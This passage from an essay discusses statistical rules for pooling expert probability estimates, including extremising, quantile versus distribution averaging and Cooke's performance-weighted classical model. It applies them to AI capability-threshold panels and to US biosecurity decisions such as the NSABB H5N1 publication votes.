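A common argument for the geometric mean of odds is that nobody would give an extreme probability without strong evidence. According to the essay, whether that is true depends on the probability people started from. Before 20 coin flips, every possible sequence has about a 1 in a million chance, so an expert needs no special evidence to give that number. Giving one particular sequence a 10 percent chance would take strong evidence, even though 10 percent looks more moderate. If few models cross a threshold, a 30 percent chance that a model crosses it may similarly need more evidence than a 0.5 percent chance.

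### Asking before or after a new test

Suppose a new test result arrives, and all five experts agree that a model past the threshold is ten times as likely to produce it as a model below the threshold. By Bayes' rule, each expert should multiply her odds by ten. The organisers could combine the old answers and then update the combined figure, or they could combine the answers after each expert has updated her own.

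| Rule | Combine, then update | Update, then combine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 45% | 29% |
| Median | 17% | 17% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 23% | 23% |

With the mean, the order makes a large difference. Theorists call a rule externally Bayesian if the order never matters. As Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, someone who controls when a piece of information comes out could otherwise use the timing to influence the combined opinion. Geometric pools are externally Bayesian. The mean isn't, even with unequal weights, unless one expert has all the weight. (The median passes in this example because there is one yes-or-no question and everyone multiplies her odds by the same number.)

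Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, question whether the order of averaging and updating should be irrelevant. An expert who thought the new result likely has made a better prediction than one who thought it unlikely, so she arguably deserves more weight. In the example, the expert who started at 30 percent found the result least surprising. If the organisers reweight each expert by the probability they had given the result, this expert's share of the weight rises from 20 to 44 percent. The average of the updated answers is then 45 percent, the same as when the organisers average first and then update. The mean's failure is therefore less serious if the organisers adjust the weights as evidence arrives, though few panels do this.

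### Why no rule has every desirable property

Two other properties seem hard to object to. If all the experts agree exactly, the combined opinion should match theirs, and the combined probability of an event should depend only on the probabilities the experts give that event. When there are at least three possible outcomes, only the mean, with equal or unequal weights, has both properties.

Geometric pooling can change the combined chance of an event depending on how the other outcomes are divided. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people both think there is a 50 percent chance of a dry day, but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Pooling their opinions about "rain" and "no rain" gives a 50 percent chance of a dry day, but pooling over "heavy rain", "light rain" and "no rain" gives 52 percent, which neither person believes. A company could run into the same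 problem by splitting "crossed the biological threshold" into several kinds of crossing, which could lower the combined chance that the model had crossed it at all.

No rule that produces a single probability can have both of these properties and be externally Bayesian unless it gives one expert all the power. Only weighted means have both properties, and a weighted mean is externally Bayesian only if one expert has all the weight.

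If every expert thinks two events are independent, the combined opinion arguably should also treat them as independent. The mean usually doesn't, which matters when organisers break an attack into steps. Suppose two experts each treat an attack's four steps as independent, but one gives each step a 10 percent chance and the other gives each step 50 percent. If the organisers average the experts' answers at each step, they get 30 percent per step, which multiplies to 0.8 percent for the whole attack. If they instead work out each expert's chance for the whole attack and then average, they get 3.1 percent, nearly four times as much.

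The second calculation makes more sense if either expert might be right. If a team completes the first step, we have some reason to believe the more optimistic expert, and so to expect success at the next step. The organisers should therefore calculate each expert's result for the whole chain before combining the results, at least when each expert has answered for every step.

Geometric pooling preserves independence here if the organisers pool over every combination of successes and failures. But Dietrich and List report that neither family of rules preserves it in general, except for rules that let one expert determine the result. They also doubt that a good rule must preserve every independence judgment, since some reflect numerical coincidence rather than beliefs about causes.

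### Extremising

For a single yes-or-no question, all the rules so far give a result between the lowest and highest answers. That can be too cautious when experts have different evidence. Suppose two experts start out thinking that a model's success rate on a task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Each then watches two attempts, both successful, and by Bayes' rule puts the chance of success next time at 75 percent. If they watched different attempts, the model has succeeded four times out of four, and the combined answer should be 83 percent. If they watched the same two attempts, it should still be 75 percent.

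Extremising means pushing a combined probability further than the average to allow for this separate evidence. A common method is to raise the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1. Without extremising, pooling can lose a lot of information. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* describes one person who sees 70 heads in 100 coin flips and another who sees 30 heads in a different 100. If they start from the same opinions and geometrically pool their updated opinions about the coin's bias, the result is what one person would believe after 50 heads in 100 flips. This has the right proportion of heads but reflects only half of the 200 flips they saw between them.

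For rare events, it matters a great deal which way the organisers push. Many researchers measure extremeness from 50 percent, so they would push a low probability towards zero. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, measure it from the probability that everyone would have given before seeing any particular evidence. It rains on about 10 percent of days in Phoenix, so they consider a 40 percent forecast of rain there more extreme than a 30 percent one. The formula then becomes:

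Extremised odds = starting odds × (pooled odds / starting odds)^a

Suppose our five experts all put the chance at 1 percent before they examined the model. Their geometric mean afterwards is 2.9 percent, which is higher, so on balance the evidence points towards danger.

| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| No extremising | 2.9% |
| a = 2, measured from 50% | 0.09% |
| a = 2, measured from 1% | 8.1% |
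| a = 5, measured from 1% | 69% |

The last row is what Bayes' rule gives if the five experts gathered completely separate evidence. If they all read the same test results, that evidence should be counted only once, and 2.9 percent is a much more reasonable answer than 69 percent. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information weakens the case for extremising and can reverse it, so that the best combined forecast is less extreme than the average.

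*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, in its model of how experts' information overlaps, extremising a combined forecast slightly, or moving it a little further from 50 percent, is more likely to help than to hurt. But experts on a threshold panel typically read the same documents and then discuss them, so they have little separate evidence. Extremising their answers would usually be a mistake, and it would be dangerous to push them towards zero simply because they were below 50 percent.

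### Averaging distributions or quantiles

Experts can also give a range for a quantity, such as how many of 1,000 teams would succeed with a model's help. There are two ways to average these ranges.

To average distributions, the organisers take each possible value and average the experts' probabilities that the true value is no higher. To average quantiles, they separately average the experts' 5th percentiles, medians and 95th percentiles. Averaging quantiles is easier because it doesn't require a complete distribution from each expert.

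Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, give an example of how averaging quantiles can go wrong. One expert's 90 percent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and overlaps with neither. Averaging the distributions gives one cluster of probability near each expert's range. If the question were how many teams would succeed, the averaged distribution would give a nearly 50 percent chance that more than 10 would, while the averaged quantiles would make this look almost impossible.

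The variance of the average distribution is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, so it grows as the experts disagree more. Cooke (2022) shows in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the variance of the quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that the two methods produce the same mean. A company that only calculates expected deaths would therefore get the same figure either way, but one that asks how likely deaths are to exceed a limit could get very different answers.

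Cooke compared the methods on 49 studies in which experts had also answered seed questions. For each study, he tested whether the true answers fell inside and outside the combined ranges about as often as they should. At the conventional 5 percent significance level, the quantile averages failed in 28 studies, and the equally weighted average distributions failed in 2. The quantile averages gave narrower ranges, which are useful only if they are accurate. Cooke and colleagues also found that the median of the average distribution was 29 percent closer to the truth than the average of the experts' medians.

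*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), however, argued for averaging quantiles, based on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that if each expert's range is already about the right width, averaging their probabilities produces a distribution that is too wide. Economic forecasters work from much the same data and get regular feedback, so their ranges may be closer to the right width than those of most experts in Cooke's studies.

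Experts on a biological weapons panel get little feedback on their estimates, may be overconfident, and may split into two camps. Averaging their probability distributions is much safer than averaging their quantiles, which can hide the possibility that the more worried camp is right.

### How well the rules predict ordinary events

In 2014, Satopää and colleagues compared several rules for combining forecasts, using predictions by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of the odds did better than the mean or the median, and moving the combined forecast further from 50% (extremising) improved it further.

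On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds again did best of the three. Its Brier score was 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if not), so lower is better. Giving more weight to recent forecasts lowered the mean's score to 0.122, a larger improvement than switching to either of the other rules. Extremising didn't help on these questions.

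These results are a good reason to use the geometric mean of odds for ordinary forecasting. They are weaker evidence about thresholds, partly because the rules give similar answers when most probabilities are moderate. For 40 and 60 percent, the mean and the geometric mean of odds are both 50 percent, but in the five-expert example, the mean is more than two and a half times the geometric mean.

Finding out which rule works better for rare events would also take a long time. Even if we had 20 models that each had the same five expert answers, and could learn for certain whether each had crossed the threshold, finding that none had would tell us little about which rule to trust. The chance of that result would be 56 percent if each model's true chance of crossing were 2.9 percent, and still 20 percent if it were 7.7 percent.

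A Brier score also counts an error equally whether it leads to a needless delay or a missed catastrophe. A rule could score best on average by ignoring worried experts who are usually wrong, then miss a catastrophe when they are right. So when a panel can't explain its highest answer, the mean seems a better default than the forecasting results suggest, even though it causes false alarms.

### Publishing the answers without a combined number

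The organisers could instead publish all five answers without combining them. A reader who sees only "7.7 percent" can't tell whether the experts roughly agreed or one was far more worried than the rest. Cooke notes that some researchers, including Morgan, oppose combining experts' distributions unless a policy decision requires it.

Elkin and Pettigrew give a theoretical argument for this approach. If the group's opinion can be a set of probabilities instead of one, keeping every expert's opinion satisfies all the properties on their list, including external Bayesianity and the preservation of independence. The impossibility result applies only to rules that must produce a single probability.

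The company still has to decide what to do. Colson and Cooke (2018) point out in *Expert Elicitation* that the model or decision that follows an elicitation often needs a single distribution. In our example, the published answers run from 0.5 to 30 percent. Three experts are below the action point of 5 percent, one is exactly on it and one is far above it, so the list alone doesn't determine whether safeguards must start.

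A company can publish the whole list of experts' answers and also apply a rule that it announced before anyone answered. For example, it could promise to act when a certain number of experts give an estimate of at least 5 percent, which doesn't require an average. If it announces no rule, its executives will still have to decide whether to start the safeguards, and outsiders won't know how they weighed the expert who said 30 percent.

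## Weighting experts by tested accuracy

To decide how much each expert's estimate should count, the organisers can ask the whole panel questions whose answers they can check, and give more weight to the people who do well. The best-known version of this method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. Researchers have since used it to study nuclear accidents, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets, and it informed decisions on the Caribbean island of Montserrat during a long volcanic eruption.

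### From seed questions to weights

The panel answers two sets of questions. The first covers the quantities the organisers want to know. The second consists of seed questions, which come from the experts' field and have answers that the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three numbers, which are her 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile. She thinks the true answer has a 5 percent chance of being below the first, a 50 percent chance of being below the second and a 95 percent chance of being below the third.

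These numbers split the possible answers into four intervals. If she judges her uncertainty well, about 5 percent of the true answers will fall in the lowest interval, 45 percent in each of the middle two and 5 percent in the highest. The organisers compare these expected shares, p₁ to p₄, with the actual shares, s₁ to s₄. For N seed questions, they calculate:

D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

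An empty interval adds nothing to D, which is zero if the shares match exactly. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were exactly right would get a D at least this large by chance, so a high score is good. It is the p-value of a chi-square test with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose expert A answers ten seed questions, and the true answers fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 times in the four intervals. Then D = 20 × (0.069 − 0.047 + 0.053 + 0), or about 1.5, and her calibration score is 0.68. Expert B's counts are 4, 1, 1 and 4, so eight of the ten true answers fell outside her ranges, when only about one should have. Her D is 27.3 and her score is 0.000005.

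An expert could get a good calibration score just by giving enormous ranges, so the organisers also calculate an information score, which is higher when she concentrates her probability in a small part of the possible range. For each question they take a background range that covers every expert's answers, plus a margin. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of this range in her four intervals, then:

Information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

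The organisers average this over the seed questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert with percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one with 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15. Each expert's weight is then proportional to:

Calibration score × information score (or zero, if her calibration score is below a cutoff)

The organisers use the weights to average the experts' probability distributions. The table adds a third expert and invented information scores.

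| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 52% |
| B | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 2.0 | 0.00001 | About 0% |
| C | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 48% |

Expert B gives the narrowest ranges but gets almost no weight. Calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of three, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

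Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes three ways to choose the cutoff. The organisers can set it so low that everyone gets some weight, fix it at a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, or try every cutoff and keep the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. The last option typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

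Small differences in calibration scores mean little. With ten questions, the best possible score is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half a true answer to fall in some intervals. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give an example of two experts with identical ranges, one of whom gets four medians exactly right. The formula counts those four answers as falling in the second interval, so she scores 0.39 while the other expert scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane also show that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with ten questions. An exact calculation gives B a score of about 0.000001 instead of 0.000005, though either would rule her out.

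### The validation evidence

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies from between 2006 and March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They scored each combined distribution as if it were an expert, multiplying its calibration and information scores. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in every study but one. This is an easy test to pass, because they used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the result.

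Colson and Cooke then set the weights with about 80 percent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would do this well less than once in 1,000 times. But the performance-weighted distribution typically scored only 1.4 times as high as the equally weighted one, compared with 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights.

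Later collections of studies have similar results. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the database to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights scored higher on the held-back questions in 42 of those studies. By 2022 Cooke had 58 studies with 615 experts. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 53 of them, on the same questions used to set the weights.

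The advantage of performance weights on held-back questions came entirely from narrower ranges. In the 33 studies, performance weights doubled the information score and cut the calibration score by about a quarter compared with equal weights, so the product of the two scores was about 1.5 times as high. In the 49 studies, calibration averaged 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a modest loss, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5.

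That is a fair defence if a client wants the most useful range overall. But a company deciding whether to start safeguards cares most about the upper end, and would usually prefer a range that is slightly too wide to one that is slightly too narrow. The combined score doesn't account for that preference.

Performance weights also improve best guesses only a little. In the 49 studies, the median of the performance-weighted distribution was typically about 12 percent closer to the truth than the median of the equally weighted one, when tested on the same questions used to set the weights.

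### Clemen's objections

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights give experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on each question. They may not when there are few seed questions. If all ten true answers fall inside an expert's ranges, five on each side of her medians, she scores 0.55. If one had fallen below its range and another above, she would have scored 0.83. She could therefore gain by deliberately giving absurd ranges for two questions.

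Cooke replies that, over a large number of questions, an expert maximises her expected score only by giving her true percentiles. Cooke adds that if each question were scored separately, someone who gave a 50 percent chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses would get the same total whether the coin landed heads 50 times or 100 times. This is a good reason to score a whole set of answers together, but ten questions are far fewer than the long-run argument assumes.

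Clemen also asked how the method performs on questions that play no part in setting the weights, which Cooke (2008) called the most important issue Clemen had raised. Clemen left out one seed question at a time, set the weights with the others and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on more studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 but no significant difference in a set of 40.

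Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time makes performance weights look worse than they are. Suppose that one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of heads, another gives it 20 percent, and it lands heads five times in ten. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their average is 50 percent. If the organisers leave out one tail, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the weighted average gives the missing tail only a 32 percent chance. A head that is left out also gets only 32 percent. The argument is correct, and holding back a fifth of the questions weakens this effect without removing it, so the 26 wins out of 33 may understate the advantage.

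### The case for equal weights

Equal weights need no seed questions and rarely fail badly. The equally weighted distributions were acceptably calibrated in 47 of the 49 studies mentioned in the previous section. In *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, Cooke and Goossens (2008) accept that there is no scientific objection to using equal weights when they are acceptably calibrated. They estimate that most full studies took one to three person-months, including time spent developing seed questions.

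Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, who mainly use the IDEA method, found support for both sides in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (2020). They had 58 people in eight groups answer 13 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The typical group's calibration score was 0.36 with both equal weights and most versions of performance weights. The optimised performance weights gave more informative distributions, with typical information scores of about 1.6 compared with 1.1. The researchers conclude that performance weights can help but that nobody can guarantee it in advance. They judged the methods on the same 13 questions that had set the weights, so the results may overstate this modest gain.

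Some experts are better than others at judging their uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues tested whether differences between experts on ten questions are mostly luck, as supporters of equal weights could argue. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real people's answers. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration score would be higher than those of 95 percent of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but this happened in 20.

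Cooke and colleagues' conclusion that equal weights can't be as good as performance weights doesn't follow. Even if experts differ in skill, ten questions may be too few to show reliably who is best, and errors in the weights can then cancel out their benefit. Economists have long had this problem when combining forecasts, where a simple average often beats weights estimated from past errors.

### When one person gets all the weight

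In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, one expert received all the weight. The choice of seed questions can affect which expert that is. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Only eight experts received weight in any of them, and for seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100 percent depending on the set.

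The weights move so much because a single answer can sharply change an expert's calibration score. If one more true answer had fallen below Expert C's range in the earlier example, making the counts 3, 3, 3 and 1, her calibration score would have dropped from 0.31 to 0.06 and her weight from 48 to 16 percent.

Concentrating the weight on one expert doesn't necessarily make the results worse. On held-back questions in the 49 studies, performance weights scored twice as high as equal weights when one expert had all the weight, and 1.4 times as high otherwise. Cooke and Goossens tell clients that giving an expert zero weight doesn't mean the expert's knowledge has no value, because other experts have already contributed it.

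This assumption is often reasonable, but it can't hold for the only panellist who has watched a model do something dangerous. If one of the five experts in the previous section's example got all the weight, the combined answer could be any of theirs, from 0.5 to 30 percent, and a single seed question might decide which. A rule that gave the whole decision to one person would also be hard to defend if she turned out to be a consultant for the company.

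Small panels may also contain no well-calibrated expert. About three-quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. If panels were drawn at random from such a pool, all members would score below 0.05 in 42 percent of three-person panels, 32 percent of four-person panels, and 3 percent of twelve-person panels. In the only one of the 33 studies where equal weighting beat accuracy weighting on the original seed questions, the panel had four members, and accuracy weighting gave all the weight to one whose calibration score was only 0.03.

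For a threshold panel, a fixed low cutoff seems safer than an optimised one, since it removes experts who score badly, like B, without giving all the weight to one person who may have been lucky on a few questions. The organisers should announce the cutoff beforehand and publish the equally weighted result next to the performance-weighted one. If only one of the two is above the limit for starting safeguards, readers will know that the choice of weights determined whether safeguards start.

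### Seed questions for a threshold panel

Hanea and Nane say the best seed questions ask experts to predict something in the same field as the main questions. The usual substitute is past results that the experts haven't seen, and past results from a neighbouring field are a last resort. Seed questions should have the same format as the main ones. Hanea and Nane recommend using at least 15, up from the eight to ten originally advised.

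| Possible seed questions | What they would test | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results of uplift trials before publication | How much a model helps people with a task | Few trials, with noisy results |
| Scores of coming models on benchmarks | Knowledge of AI progress | Little connection to what stops an attacker |
| Success rates of beginners at harmless laboratory techniques | Knowledge of how novices fail | No AI or hostile intent involved |
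| Coming figures on cyber intrusions, real or simulated | Knowledge of how attacks fail and what they cost | Mostly common crimes, not catastrophes |

Uplift trials are closest to the main question. A panel could have estimated the results of Anthropic's trials before the company published them. But the company's own staff may already know such results, and in a small trial an expert's estimate can be wrong by chance. Organisers also cannot count questions about ten results from one trial as ten independent tests. A Dutch study of flood defences had 47 seed questions, but these relied on repeated readings from the same measuring stations, so the analysts counted them as ten when comparing experts' scores with those in other studies.

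Experts could be weighted by how well they predict AI benchmark scores, which are plentiful and arrive within weeks, but this could favor the wrong people. Most of the biology experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study predicted that AI would match top virologists on a troubleshooting test years later than it did. A seed question about this would have lowered their weights, even though it tests knowledge of AI progress, not of laboratory work.

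Success rates in teaching laboratories look more promising as test questions. Organisers could ask experts to predict what share of first-year students will complete a routine, harmless procedure on their first attempt, then check the predictions after the next class. This would test whether the experts know which practical steps novices get stuck on, without giving anyone dangerous information.

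Because these questions test different knowledge, organisers would need separate weights for each part of the risk estimate. Someone who predicts benchmark scores well shouldn't get more influence over the estimate of the number of terrorist groups. With 15 seed questions for each of four parts, every panellist would have to answer 60. Having specialists answer seed questions only for their own part would be more practical, but it would leave few experts to weight in each.

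The time needed to test experts is another obstacle. Hemming and colleagues found it difficult to write questions whose answers would be known within three to six months, even about a reef that scientists monitor closely. A company may release its next model before the answers are known. A standing panel could build a record over several years and avoid starting again for each model.

### Attacks that nobody has attempted

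Even a good record on seed questions may not show who is right about an attack that has never happened. Cooke and Goossens point out that this difficulty is normal, since people consult experts only about things they can't measure. Researchers can't poison people to measure a chemical's toxicity, but they can ask toxicologists seed questions about other species. If no relevant seed questions exist, Cooke and Goossens say, organisers should drop performance weights and just describe the range of opinion.

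Skill on test questions may only partly carry over to the questions of interest. Overconfidence is probably partly a habit, so someone whose ranges are much too narrow for laboratory success rates may well give ranges that are too narrow for attacks. Knowledge carries over less well. Cooke and Goossens cite evidence that people's performance on general-knowledge questions doesn't predict how well they do in their own field. Even questions from the right field can be poor tests of expertise. In a study of space debris, the seed questions were about how many tracked particles had entered orbit in particular years, but the experts had no knowledge of individual years.

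Hanea and Nane report that, in a couple of studies, experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how strongly quantities depend on each other. Estimating an attack's chance of success from its steps requires judging that dependence, as the earlier example of skilled and unskilled teams showed. Seed questions about single success rates could therefore give more weight to experts who are worse at combining the steps.

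Studies on related subjects in the database had mixed results. In a study of biological agents, with 12 experts and 12 seed questions, performance weights scored about twice as high as equal weights on held-back questions. In a study of political violence, with 16 experts and 21 seed questions, performance weights scored half as high as equal weights, even on the questions used to set the performance weights.

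Seed questions are also worst at testing the upper tail of an expert's estimates, which matters most for a catastrophe. A well-calibrated expert should expect the true answer to exceed her 95th percentile on 5 percent of questions, or an average of 0.5 out of ten. Even if her true rate is 15 percent, there is a 20 percent chance that none of the ten answers will exceed it. Nobody would then notice that she sets her 95th percentile too low.

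The usual form of the classical model works for quantities, such as how many of 1,000 teams would succeed. Cooke also proposed a version for the probability of a single event, such as whether an AI model has crossed a threshold, but Hanea and Nane report that few people have applied it and that it needs many more seed questions. A company using the classical model would do better to ask its panel about quantities and work out from the answers whether the AI model has crossed the threshold.

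### Performance weights in AI exercises

The published results of the main AI exercises don't use performance weights. Anthropic and the Forecasting Research Institute reported simple counts and medians.

The institute used a related approach when it included superforecasters. Colson and Cooke compare this selection to performance weighting, because the project that first identified superforecasters in effect gave zero weight to 98 percent of its participants. But that project's questions were about current events, such as elections and wars. By Cooke and Goossens's standard, these are poor seed questions for someone estimating how often a novice's laboratory work would fail.

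## How biosecurity bodies turned divided opinion into rules

US government bodies that deal with biological threats have had to act on divided expert opinion without any test of which experts were most accurate. One board voted, the health department kept a list under review, and the Department of Homeland Security used experts' probability estimates in a computer model. Critics later examined all three procedures publicly.

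### The votes on two bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on research that people could misuse. Its members have backgrounds in biology, medicine, law and national security. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US medical research, manages the board.

In October 2011, eight members of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity received two unpublished papers, one from Ron Fouchier's laboratory and one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's. Both showed that the H5N1 bird flu virus could become transmissible between mammals. The rest of the board's 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, they reviewed the papers for more than five weeks, exchanging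 hundreds of emails and holding over 24 hours of phone calls.

On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. It had never recommended such a restriction before. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher on the board, stressed that nobody could take the details back once they were out. When the recommendation became public in December, the chair, Paul Keim, called the worst-case scenarios "just enormous", as Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported.

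In February 2012, Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data at a closed meeting of the World Health Organization. They explained that their viruses didn't necessarily kill the infected animals, which not everyone had understood. The participants, mostly academic flu researchers, wanted both papers published in full. Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised them, and NIH asked the board to review the new versions on 29 and 30 March.

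This time the 18 voting members unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific revisions. The health secretary accepted the advice in April, and both papers appeared within months.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought that nobody could soon misuse Fouchier's paper as written, that the findings might help officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation on flu. The minority thought the paper would enable misuse immediately. They also doubted the findings would help much in the near future, because the virus might evolve differently in nature.

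The vote therefore combined a judgment about danger with one about benefits. A member could have voted yes because she thought the paper harmless, or because she thought it dangerous but too useful to withhold. Separate votes on danger and benefits would have distinguished these two reasons.

The board also presumed in favour of publishing. In its report, it supported unrestricted communication unless the information could be directly misused to create a significant near-term risk, or the risks were too great for any benefit to justify. Keim said that even the 12 who voted yes were uneasy, because they weren't sure how dangerous Fouchier's virus was. Under a rule-out standard, which would have reversed the burden of proof, that unease would probably have been enough to keep the restriction.

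### What the vote left out

By March, partial publication was no longer practical, so the board had to choose between publishing Fouchier's paper in full and not publishing it at all. The NIH director told members that export controls and freedom-of-information laws would prevent anyone from quickly setting up a system to share the details selectively. Keim and several others said afterwards that they would have preferred controlled access. The 12-to-6 vote doesn't show how many members voted for their second choice.

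The 12-to-6 vote doesn't show what the members who didn't vote thought, either. The board had 22 voting members the previous autumn, and if the other four had all voted against, the result would have been 12 to 10.

Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a leaked letter that officials had designed the meeting to produce its result. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises the letter, and Osterholm directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP News. He wrote that the speakers on whether less skilled people could repeat the experiments did similar research, so the board's decision would affect them. He also wrote that the board heard from nobody who did frontline work to track and control H5N1, and he called the classified security briefing one of the most incomplete he had heard.

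Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, rejected the charge point by point. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she said staff had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and found no comments from Osterholm. She also said that officials from the US agriculture department and the World Health Organization had represented surveillance work, and that many members had found the security briefing thorough. She answered the complaint about a lack of disinterested experts by saying that the board itself consisted of experts chosen for their impartiality.

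Her answers about surveillance and the agenda are reasonable. The last one is weaker, because a board with lawyers and public health specialists still needs independent advice on a particular laboratory technique. NIH had also funded both projects, and it funded some board members' research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish both papers, admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending his funder, though he said he followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". Even so, a funder that wants credible advice shouldn't manage the panel that judges its projects. AI companies have the same problem when they choose and pay the experts who assess their models.

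David Relman, another dissenter, said he hadn't had enough time to assess new data that hadn't yet been peer reviewed. Members had two hours to read the revised papers, a day of briefings and a day to deliberate. Their second decision would have had a better basis if they had received the data a few weeks earlier and, like experts in an IDEA panel, recorded their opinions privately before they met.

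### Categories for risky research

The votes decided what to do with two papers but didn't set a rule for later ones. The board noted that no specific guidelines existed for weighing the risks and benefits of such flu experiments. It also wanted projects reviewed early, before there were results to publish. On the first day of the March meeting, the government released a policy that required federal agencies to identify and monitor risky projects they funded.

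In May 2024 the White House science office issued a broader policy with two categories. Research falls into Category 1 if it uses a specified pathogen or toxin, experts can reasonably expect it to have one of nine listed outcomes, and its results could be directly misused to cause serious harm. Category 2 covers work that could reasonably be expected to create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. Both a federal department and the researcher's institution must review Category 2 work.

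Anyone can check whether a pathogen is on the list, but deciding what an experiment can "reasonably" be expected to produce takes a forecast, and experts will sometimes disagree about it. Requiring both conditions keeps most harmless research out of the review, but a dangerous experiment with an unlisted pathogen can fall outside Category 1. Category 2 covers some of these experiments because it depends on what the work might create.

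On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had a new policy. Such research makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The order lists seven outcomes and covers research that could have "significant societal consequences", a phrase as hard to apply as "significantly help" in Anthropic's threshold. The order gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and the office missed that deadline in September 2025.

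### Scoring the select agent list

The United States also keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health. Laboratories that hold them must follow special security rules. When deciding what to list, the health secretary is required by a 2002 law to consider how an agent affects people, how contagious it is, whether treatments and vaccines exist, and other relevant factors, such as the needs of children.

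For years, specialists ranked the agents with no fixed scoring system. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* (2022) tested a more systematic method to support the official review. The researchers, who came from government agencies, a national laboratory and a contractor, scored 73 pathogens on 15 criteria. Each score ran from 0 to 10, with written definitions for the even numbers. The researchers took the scores from published studies, and specialists in each pathogen then checked them.

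In the simplest version, a pathogen's total is:

Total = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₅a₁₅

Here a₁ to a₁₅ are its scores and w₁ to w₁₅ are the weights of the criteria. To set the weights, the researchers asked 13 specialists to rank the criteria. Ten of them put the fatality rate first, but they disagreed about much of the rest. The group agreed to stop debating the exact order and sort the criteria into three classes, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. The five criteria in the top class then carried 52 percent of the total weight, compared with 33 percent if all 15 had counted equally.

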